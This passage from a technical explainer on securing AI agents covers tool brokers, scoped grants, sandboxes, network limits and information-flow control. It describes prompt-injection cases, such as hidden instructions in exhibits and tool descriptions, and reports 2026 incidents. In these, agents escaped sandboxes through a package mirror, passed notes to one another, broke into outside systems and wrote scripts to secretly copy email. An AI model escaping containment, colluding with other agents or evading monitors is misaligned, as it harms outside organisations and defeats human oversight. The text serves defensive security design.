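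4. It obtains a short-lived credential for the mail service, which neither the model nor the harness receives. Injected text can't persuade a model to reveal a password that was never in its context, and a thief who copies the credential from the broker can use it only briefly.

5. It sends the email itself, using the arguments it has just checked. If it merely approved the call and left the sending to the harness, a faulty harness could swap the attachment after the check.

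6. It filters the mail service's response. Podala Narasimha's gateway strips markup that attackers often use to hide instructions, limits the response's size and labels it as tool output. This makes prompt injection less likely but can't rule it out.

7. It records the request, the decision and the result, including for calls it refused. A sudden run of refusals often means that an injected instruction is at work, and the harness can't remove it from the broker's log.

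The agent can reach the mail service only through the broker, so the firm can also cut off its access quickly. Once the broker stops accepting the agent's identity, the agent can't send any mail, even if its process is still running.

Published measurements of delay cover only parts of this path. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as a preview in 2026, checks MCP tool calls against an operator's rules. In Microsoft's microbenchmarks, the check added less than a millisecond per call for typical rule sets. Uppala's proxy also added little delay. Neither test included obtaining a grant or a mail credential, so a complete broker would be slower, though probably still fast compared with the model's response time.

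There is less evidence on how much harm brokers prevent. Microsoft tried 45 adversarial prompts on an agent protected only by safety instructions in its prompt, and more than a quarter succeeded. However, Microsoft's announcement gives no comparable figure for the agent with the toolkit on. The toolkit also checks each call separately, so it would miss a harmful series of calls that are each permitted.

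### Grants and the arguments they cover

Most designs for grants build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing a password. An authorization server, which the firm might run itself, prompts the person to approve the access and then issues a token. The broker either verifies the server's signature on the token or queries the server to check that the token is valid.

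The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a draft that applies OAuth to agents. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call their framework the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). They published their last version as individual authors, version 03, on 6 July 2026. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the original draft's status page, last updated on 9 September. Version 00 of the new document appeared in September. It is still a work in progress, and nobody is legally required to follow it.

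A common shortcut is to treat a click in the agent's chat window as authorization, as when the window shows "Send this email?" and the lawyer clicks yes. Kasselman and colleagues write in the draft that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the adopted version keeps that wording. The harness displays the question and reports the answer, so a faulty or compromised harness could show the lawyer one recipient and report approval for another, or report a click that never happened. Under AIMS, the authorization server has to obtain the approval, for example through a notification on the lawyer's phone, and then issue a grant that the broker can verify. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that mid-task approvals may need further design work, because the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't suit them well.

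Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the difference with invented records for an agent much like the case agent. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents that changes if the file does. For one email, the authorization server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash. For a second email, sent to `press@example.net`, the agent's log shows a confirmation under the lawyer's account, but the server's complete log has no grant. The second email broke the policy, though the lawyer may well have meant to send it.

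A grant for the case agent's email could look like this:

```
User         the lawyer who made the request
Agent        case-agent
Action       send_email, once
Recipient    counsel@marlowe.example
Attachment   hash 7c1e...b2
Valid until  10:12
```

If the grant named only the action, it would also allow an email to the opposing party. If it named the recipient but not the file, the agent could still send counsel the draft with the partner's private notes, which both policies in the previous section failed to block. The hash prevents this if the lawyer approved the final version, because the draft has a different hash and the broker refuses to send it. The hash doesn't help if the lawyer approves the draft without reading it. Zhao points out that a grant doesn't show that the person who approved it understood it.

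The drawback of naming the arguments is that the lawyer can't approve the email until the agent has written it, and every new email needs another approval. Zhao's policy reduces the number by letting one grant list several documents for one recipient. (A later section covers what happens when people have to approve too many requests.)

AIMS doesn't yet require grants this specific. It leaves the policy to each operator, and Zhao notes that its minimum audit record includes the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. AIMS does recommend something similar for the separate services that may make up a single tool. They can pass each other a transaction token that is tied to details such as a payment amount and can't be used if those details change. Podala Narasimha's gateway similarly ties each human approval to a hash of the tool's name and arguments and sets it to expire,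 so the agent can't reuse it for a different call. The question was still open in September 2026, when the working group's mailing list (IETF, 2026) had a thread on binding OAuth-authorized calls to specific tool-call arguments.

The word "grant" can also be confusing, because OAuth uses it for permissions that no person has approved. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The exchange shows which agent is asking, but not that a lawyer approved a particular email. Zhao's policy therefore doesn't count grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf.

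### Pinned tool descriptions

The broker also controls what the model reads about each tool. An MCP server supplies the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of its arguments. The model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool, so a sentence added there can work as an instruction, as it did in tests by Sakib and colleagues.

A server can pass the firm's review and change a tool's description months later. For example, someone who has broken into the server could add an instruction to the description of `send_email` to always attach the complete case folder. The tool's name, its arguments and the email's recipient would stay the same, so the case agent's policy would allow the email, and counsel would receive every private draft in the folder.

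The broker detects such changes by pinning the description. When a reviewer approves a tool, the broker stores a hash of its name, description and arguments. Whenever the server sends its list of tools, the broker computes the hash again and compares the two. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway rejects or quarantines the server if a hash has changed.

Changing one character produces a different hash, so the broker detects every edit, but it can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from an attack. A person therefore has to read the new description before the broker stores its hash. If the broker accepted new descriptions automatically, pinning the hash wouldn't stop the attacker's sentence from reaching the model.

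Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including any hidden instruction the reviewer missed. To help catch such instructions, Microsoft's toolkit scans for suspicious text in tool descriptions, and for names that imitate other tools, before the model sees them. A scanner may miss unfamiliar wording, so it can support human review but not replace it.

The hash also doesn't cover the program behind the description. A server could keep the same description and start copying every email to a stranger. For servers that the operator runs itself, Podala Narasimha also pins the software by accepting only signed copies from an internal registry. An operator can't do this for a server that another company runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends a stricter review for such remote servers, fixed versions for approved tools, and an expiry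 date on each review. A developer's agent could keep using a server for up to a day after it loses approval, because the programming tools that AWS describes typically update their list of approved servers every 24 hours.

### Gateways that allow every registered tool

AWS warns that, by default, its gateway doesn't refuse calls that the operator hasn't permitted. Once an operator adds a service, any agent that can reach the gateway can call that service's tools. If the law firm connected its billing system for an accounts agent, the case agent could use it too, even though nobody had decided that it should.

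To prevent this, the operator has to add AWS's separate policy engine, which refuses calls that no rule permits, or write custom code that checks access. In log-only mode, the engine records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. This is useful for testing new rules on live traffic, but if the operator forgets to switch to enforcement, the engine will keep letting forbidden calls through. The operator can test the protection by having the case agent call a billing tool and confirming that the call fails.

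### A second credential for the same system

A broker can't check a call that never reaches it. Built-in tools gave Kodathala's agents a way around the gateway, and a forgotten credential can do the same. Suppose the firm tested the case agent before it had a broker and left a key for the mail account in a configuration file. An agent with a file tool and a command line could read the key and send email directly, and the broker would have no record of it.

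Kasselman and colleagues advise against using fixed keys of this kind for agents. Such keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace, and work for anyone who has a copy, without identifying who is using them. The firm should cancel any such key when it installs the broker. It can also block the agent from connecting directly to the mail server, as the next section explains.

As another protection, the destination system can check requests itself. Podala Narasimha adds rules to the Kubernetes API server, which receives every request to change the cluster. An agent that steals a token and contacts the API server directly still can't delete a running program, because the server rejects such requests from agents' accounts. For email, the equivalent would be a mail gateway that delivers an agent's message only if it finds a matching grant. Zhao also recommends this.

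Podala Narasimha's sample rule, however, applies only to accounts in the part of the cluster reserved for agents. Calls that pass through the gateway reach the API server from separate tool servers with their own accounts. The sample would therefore stop a direct call from an agent but not a harmful call that a misconfigured gateway had let through. The written description of the architecture calls for rules that cover both kinds of account, so operators should extend the sample before using it.

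### A broker with more authority than its users

A broker that serves every lawyer in the firm may need access to every case folder. If a trainee who has no right to see case 2418 asks an agent to summarise it, the document system receives a request with the broker's credential. That credential can open any folder, so the system returns the files. Surapani and colleagues discuss this as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person making the request may not have. AWS warns of the same result when an operator doesn't pass on the user's identity, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

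Podala Narasimha's gateway avoids this by exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool server then allows only what both of them may do. If the broker also requires a grant, the permitted calls are

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *G*

where *U* is the set of calls the user may make, *A* the set the agent may make, and *G* the set the grant covers. The trainee can't use the agent to open case 2418, because that folder is outside *U*. A partner with access to both cases can't use the case agent to open it either, because it is outside *A*.

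The exchange gives the tool server a new token instead of the one the user presented. Kasselman and colleagues advise against tools forwarding the tokens they receive, because this increases the risk that someone will steal one and use it to attack other services.

Many existing systems can't accept a token that names two parties. For its gateway's outgoing calls, AWS describes using a role with fixed permissions, an API key, or an OAuth credential that belongs to the service, none of which belongs to the individual user. Unless the operator passes on the user's identity separately, only the gateway's policy limits what each user may do. In AWS's example, a rule lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. If that rule contained a mistake, a clinician could change any appointment that the gateway's credential can reach.

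Holding many credentials also makes a broker an attractive target. Podala Narasimha reduces the damage from a break-in by dividing the credentials among the tool servers, each with its own narrow account. The server that handles configuration files, for instance, can propose a change but can't apply it. The design still depends heavily on the gateway and its policy engine, and Podala Narasimha lists flaws in the policy engine among the remaining risks.

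### When the broker is down

An operator has to decide in advance what happens to calls when the broker fails. If the system refuses them all, counsel may receive the summary late, or the lawyer can send it by hand. If the system lets them through, the summary arrives on time, but the system also sends any email triggered by an injection. Letting calls through also gives attackers a reason to overload the broker, because doing so turns off its checks.

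If the broker holds the only mail credential, the agent can't send email without the broker. To let emails through without it, the firm would have to give the agent its own credential, which the agent could use to bypass the broker at any time. In practice, the choice of whether to let emails through therefore mostly concerns the components the broker depends on.

| Component that fails | If the broker refuses calls | If the broker lets calls through |
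|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Emails stop, except under signed grants that are still valid | The agent sends emails that nobody has approved |
| Policy engine | All calls stop | The agent can send the folder to the rival address |
| Store of mail credentials | Emails stop | Emails stop anyway, because the broker can't log in |
| Log | Calls stop although the other checks still work | Emails go out without an entry in the broker's log |

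If the authorization server goes down, the broker can still verify a signed token by itself, so a grant the lawyer has already approved remains usable until it expires. A token that the broker has to check with the server stops working immediately. But if the lawyer withdraws an approval, the broker may keep accepting a signed token until it expires. If tokens last five minutes, an approved email can still go out up to five minutes into an outage, and a withdrawn grant remains usable for at most five minutes.

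Refusing calls whenever a component is down causes more downtime as the number of components grows. If the broker and the four components in the table each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all five would be working 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time. The agent would be unable to send email for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it depended on one component. For a law firm that can send an urgent email by hand, this is probably better than many hours of unchecked email. That may not hold for an agent that keeps a hospital system running, where a refused call could itself cause harm.

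Podala Narasimha's sample rule for the Kubernetes API server refuses a change if the server can't evaluate the rule. The rule runs inside the API server, so there is no separate policy service whose failure could cause an outage. This approach works only for checks that the destination system can perform itself.

Instead of refusing the email outright, an operator can hold it in a queue until the broker recovers. The broker should check the grant and the policy again before sending the email, since the grant may have expired or the lawyer may have withdrawn it. A call that was in progress when the broker failed is harder to handle. The mail service may have accepted the email before the broker could record it, in which case trying again would send counsel a second copy. The broker should look for the message in the mail service's records and try again only if it isn't there.

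## Sandboxes, network limits and the incidents of 2026

A broker cannot contain an agent that can reach the network another way. Suppose the case agent has a command line, which it uses to turn scanned exhibits into text. The broker will block an email sending the folder to the rival address, but a short script could upload the folder to any website that accepts files, without using the mail tool or the mail credential.

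Operators run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files an agent can open, what its programs can do and where they can send data. These limits apply to every program the agent starts, including scripts it writes.

### Files and processes

The surest way to keep an agent from opening a file is to leave the file out of the sandbox. The broker's rule about file paths applies only to `read_file` calls, and a script can open a file without making one. The firm can make only `/cases/2417/` from its document system available for reading, so that a script can't open files from case 2418.

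Process limits restrict what a running program can request from the operating system. The agent's programs run under an account without administrator rights, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses requests that could give those programs more control over the machine. This also blocks some legitimate work, since the agent can't install system-wide software and tools that inspect other running programs may not work.

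A sandbox's isolation also depends on what it shares with the host machine. Containers share the host's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel can expose everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to find a flaw in the software separating the virtual machine from the host. Virtual machines usually need more memory than containers and take longer to start.

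### Network limits and the work they block

A sandbox can block all outbound network traffic, or block it by default with a few exceptions. Each exception allows some useful work but also gives the agent a possible way out of the sandbox.

| Network limit | What the agent can still do | Work it blocks | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No egress | Use what is already in the sandbox | Web research, new software, tasks that depend on linked files | A flaw in the sandbox |
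| Domain allowlist | Contact the listed sites | Anything on a site that nobody listed | A listed site that accepts uploads |
| Package mirror | Install software from an internal server | Software the mirror doesn't offer | A flaw in the mirror, which has its own internet access |
| Offline copy of the web | Search and read saved pages | Current information, real accounts and forms | A flaw or wrong setting in the surrounding network |

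A domain allowlist is a weak limit if users can upload to a listed site. If the firm allows a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a program, the agent could also upload case documents there, using a login that an attacker planted in an exhibit. A stricter rule allows only certain kinds of request to certain pages. To apply it, the filter has to read the request, which usually means decrypting it first.

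Most software depends on packages, which are ready-made components that developers download from public registries. A package mirror is a server inside the operator's network that fetches packages for the agent, so the agent never contacts a registry. But the agent's isolation then depends on the mirror fetching packages and doing nothing else.

The operator can avoid the mirror by installing the necessary packages when it builds the sandbox. The case agent would lose nothing, because its task never changes, but a programming agent would be stuck whenever it needed a package that nobody had foreseen.

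### OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, combines several of these limits. The operator sets a policy through a central gateway. Inside each sandbox, a component called the supervisor starts the agent as a restricted process and enforces the policy on its files, connections and credentials.

OpenShell blocks all outbound connections by default. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor's proxy allows a connection only if a single policy entry matches the destination host, the port and the program making the connection. Because the proxy checks the program, the firm can let the harness contact the broker without giving the same access to a script the agent has written. The system that runs the sandbox also provides an outer network barrier.

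In simplified notation, the case agent's sandbox could have these settings:

```
Files     /cases/2417/       read only
          system software    read only
          /sandbox/          read and write
          anything else      refuse

Network   broker.firm.example, port 443, from the harness only
          anything else      refuse
```

NVIDIA's OpenShell sends the harness's requests to the language model through a proxy, which keeps the model provider's credential away from the agent. Operators can change the network and model settings while the agent is running, but they must create a new sandbox to change the file or process limits.

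These defaults can block ordinary work. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, which documents an early version of OpenShell, reports that the coding agent Claude Code ran without changes, but that the proxy refused requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to its own model until the operator wrote a complete policy for it. OpenShell also blocks connections that lead to internal addresses, even if the operator has permitted the site. If a package still fails to install after the operator has allowed its host, NVIDIA recommends installing it when building the sandbox.

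Operators are expected to start with a narrow policy and widen it. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a cycle in which the operator watches the log of refused connections, edits the policy and loads the new version without restarting the agent. NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product that uses OpenShell, holds a request to an unlisted site and prompts the operator to approve or deny it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*.

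The agent can also draft an exception itself after a refusal. NVIDIA advises that a proposal allow one type of request to the smallest safe part of a site. But an agent following an injected instruction could propose the narrow exception that the attacker needs. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the task requires the connection at all.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some also came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

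The agents worked in containers with a command line and other tools. Some tasks allowed limited access to web pages through a cache, while others were meant to have no internet access. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package mirror, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
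|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror, then left notes for each other on it | Nobody intervened |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | An OpenAI team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the mirror | An alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but they let it continue |
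| 4–7 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Staff found the compromise on 5 July, rebuilt the mirror and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw in the mirror | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face on 20 July |

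The ban on direct connections stopped some attempts. On 9 July, an agent that had already broken out of its container tried to contact the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror, which had its own access. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents access to such a proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some tasks needed packages, and that its controls balanced security and usefulness against the threat as it understood it then.

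The mirror also connected agents that should have been separate. Many of them used the same credential to access it, which let them leave files for each other without exploiting any flaw. An agent that found a way out could then tell the others, so running the agents separately no longer provided much protection.

Staff missed two chances to stop the agents before July. One team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, but a different team responded to the failure of 4 July, and the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. On 27 June, responders correctly traced suspicious network scanning to ExploitGym and knew that the agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the run did not need to stop.

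The first repair fixed the flaw OpenAI had found but left the mirror's connection to the internet in place. Staff removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. About 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, an agent had reached the internet through it again.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Over the next five days, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff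 found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

The agents persisted partly because they had tasks they could not do. The agent that first tried to get out, on 8 May, had a spreadsheet task that needed files on Google Drive, which the network limit blocked. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around missing tools. An operator that blocks a connection should therefore also let the agent report that it can't finish, and should not reward it for finding another route.

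### OpenAI's repairs and the failure of 20 September

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation, blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes and cut off their access to the mirror, which it later removed from that environment. It also required a virtual machine for each sandbox. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. JFrog fixed the mirror, and Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the new version's release notes. Hugging Face closed both routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

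OpenAI's longer-term plan is to put one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster, so that breaking one doesn't open the other, and to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Models in training now use saved and indexed web pages, which OpenAI calls an offline world, instead of the live internet.

The new arrangement failed on 20 September. A wrong setting in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, allowed a research model to leave its offline environment and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused its frontier training.

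California later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In its complaint of 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which reports the complaint, notes that no court has tested the allegations. If the allegation about September is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape since July but still could not stop one automatically.

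During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim is narrower than finding no route at all, and it depends on the monitors working. The agents did find previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to pass messages between machines through shared hardware. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

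By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described sandboxes inside virtual machines, with further barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company continues to test these with its strongest models. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

OpenAI says that the stricter limits required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not gone as far as an air gap, a complete physical separation from the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world. The offline world costs less, but it doesn't let agents practise on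 live websites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but doesn't specify those safeguards.

### The Australian Medicare portal and later disclosures

Outsiders sometimes waited much longer than Hugging Face to learn about an incident. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A system's owner has no particular reason to replace credentials or search logs until it knows about an intrusion, and old logs may be lost in the meantime.

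In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described a research model that tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed.

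An incident disclosed on 18 November is closer to the case agent's work. After its context was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them and sent no email, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection. A sandbox that lets the case agent connect only to the broker would stop such a script from contacting a mail server. If the script sent its copies through the broker, the rule about recipients would block them.

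### Tests at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Tests at companies other than OpenAI also reached real systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ETV Bharat includes Google among the companies with similar cases.

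Three Claude models broke into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. One of the models also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

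Unlike OpenAI's failure in July, a misconfigured test lets an agent reach the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw, because somebody has connected its environment by mistake. The operator can check for such mistakes before each run by confirming that an attempt to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox fails. That check would not have found the flaw in OpenAI's mirror, because direct connections from the sandbox did fail.

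The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoided the danger to outsiders by simulating the targets as well. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These percentages measure how often a model went beyond its task when it had the opportunity, not how often it escaped, since the attacks never left the simulation.

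### What carries over to deployed agents

The Hugging Face attack happened in conditions that few operators would reproduce. The agents' task was to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some agents could also reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

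After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its production settings would have helped. In preliminary experiments on the same kind of task, the harness and standing instructions from its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. This result favours OpenAI's own products, and an operator can't tell from a relative reduction how often the behaviour would still occur. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a deployed agent, such as the case agent, would behave as the July agents did.

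Deployed agents can also be more exposed than agents in a test. They often have live internet access and real credentials, and they read text from strangers. The case agent might never look for a new security flaw on its own, but an opponent's exhibit could direct it to one. Safeguards in released products also have flaws. In a review of OpenAI's systems, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass their security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

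The weaknesses in the network design carry over more directly, because they don't depend on the agent's motive. Any service that an agent can reach and that can reach the internet is a possible way out. In the case agent's sandbox, that service is the broker. A flaw in the broker could give the case agent a way out, as the flaws in the mirror did for OpenAI's agents, so the firm should run the broker on a separate machine with its own egress filter. If that filter allows connections only to the mail server, the authorization server and the few other systems the broker needs, an agent that takes over the broker still can't upload the folder to an arbitrary website. But it could misuse the mail credential, so it helps if the mail gateway checks grants too.

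Firms that run several agents should also give each one its own credential and storage space, so that the agents can't leave each other messages as OpenAI's did. Someone has to decide before an alert arrives who may stop an agent and which alerts require it. A rule that ends the run after any attempt to contact an unlisted address would hardly interfere with the case agent's work, which never requires one, but it would make a research agent useless, since that agent tries new addresses all day.

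### Why the incidents give no failure rate

The number of incidents alone doesn't show how often sandboxes fail, because companies rarely report runs in which containment held. Eighty escapes would be a failure rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs, but 0.0008% in ten million.

The number of escapes is uncertain. California's complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right, the public knew of at most a third of them. The larger number isn't a count of successful attacks, and it leaves out any incidents OpenAI hasn't found.

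A rate per run would mislead even if both counts were complete, because the runs were not independent. Before an agent found a way through the mirror, runs looked safely contained. Once that agent had shared the method, many others could use it within days. An operator that had recorded thousands of runs without incident before 26 May could have calculated a very low failure rate that would have been useless by July.

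## Tracking where data came from

Suppose the law firm lets the case agent send one more kind of email, a short acknowledgement to the opposing party's lawyer when new exhibits arrive. The next exhibit contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to mention the firm's settlement figure in its reply. The agent, which has already read the partner's settlement memo, replies that the firm has received Exhibit 14 and would settle for $400,000.

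The allowlist permits this email because the agent may use the tool, the recipient is on the list and there is no attachment to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible message. A filter that searched for the exact figure would miss a paraphrase such as "just under half a million". To catch the leak, the broker has to know which documents influenced the text.

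Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to it, and checks those labels before each tool call. This supplements the checks on the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues propose also checking, at each call, whether the content that prompted the call was entitled to use that authority.

### Labels for trust and confidentiality

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. A trust label marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If a program or model derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* carries the restrictions of both:

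*z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A language model may draw on anything in its context, so its output gets the combined label of everything it has read. The table shows how the case agent's label changes as it works.

| What the agent reads | Label of that item | Agent's combined label |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
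| Settlement memo | Trusted; firm and outside counsel | Trusted; firm and outside counsel |
| Exhibit 14 | Untrusted; firm, outside counsel and opposing lawyer | Untrusted; firm and outside counsel |

Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a tool that sends data out if every recipient is permitted to read the data. They also allow it if the agent chose the call using only trusted data, so that a lawyer can deliberately release a confidential document.

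The email with the settlement figure meets neither condition. The opposing lawyer isn't allowed to read the memo, and the agent had read the exhibit before it wrote the email. The broker therefore refuses the call, no matter how the agent phrased the figure. The broker still allows the summary for outside counsel, because counsel may read everything that went into it.

Labels could also stop the agent from sending counsel the draft with the partner's private notes, if the firm had marked that draft as readable only internally. But if the agent had read only trusted documents, the exception for deliberate releases would still allow the agent to send it. A firm that worries more about mistakes than delays could remove the exception for such files.

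A single label for the whole session also blocks harmless emails. After reading the memo and the exhibit, the agent can't tell the opposing lawyer that Exhibit 14 has arrived. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, session-wide labels are reliable but impractical for interactive agents. Labels on individual items keep the agent useful, but they can miss a dependency if an attacker blurs the boundaries between sources.

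### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the documents out of the context of the model that decides what to do. It builds on the developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it on newer models.

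A planning model sees only the lawyer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program before anything has opened a document. For the case agent, a simplified version might be:

```
memo    = read_file("/cases/2417/settlement-memo.pdf")
exhibit = read_file("/cases/2417/exhibit-14.pdf")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these documents.", memo, exhibit)
send_email("counsel@marlowe.example", summary)
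send_email("clerk@rival.example", "We have received Exhibit 14.")
```

An interpreter, a program that carries out the code line by line, reads the two files and stores them in variables. The planning model named the variables but never sees their contents. A separate reading model then receives both documents and writes the summary. This model can't call tools, so if it follows the hidden instruction, the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The interpreter gives `summary` the combined label of the memo and the exhibit.

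Before sending each email, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the operator's policy. The policy allows the summary to go to outside counsel. It also allows the acknowledgement to go to the opposing lawyer, because the text came from the planning model, which had read neither document. If the program had put `summary` in the email to the opposing lawyer, the interpreter would have blocked it.

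A document can still affect which parts of the program run. If the program alerts counsel whenever an exhibit mentions a deadline, the opposing party can trigger an alert by putting a deadline in an exhibit. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The exhibit can't add a step to the program, but a malicious tool description could, so the operator still needs to pin the tool descriptions.

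### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among several agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. They set no policies on labels, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. With CaMeL in every agent, attack success fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% had succeeded against Claude Fable 5, so the test could show little benefit for those two.

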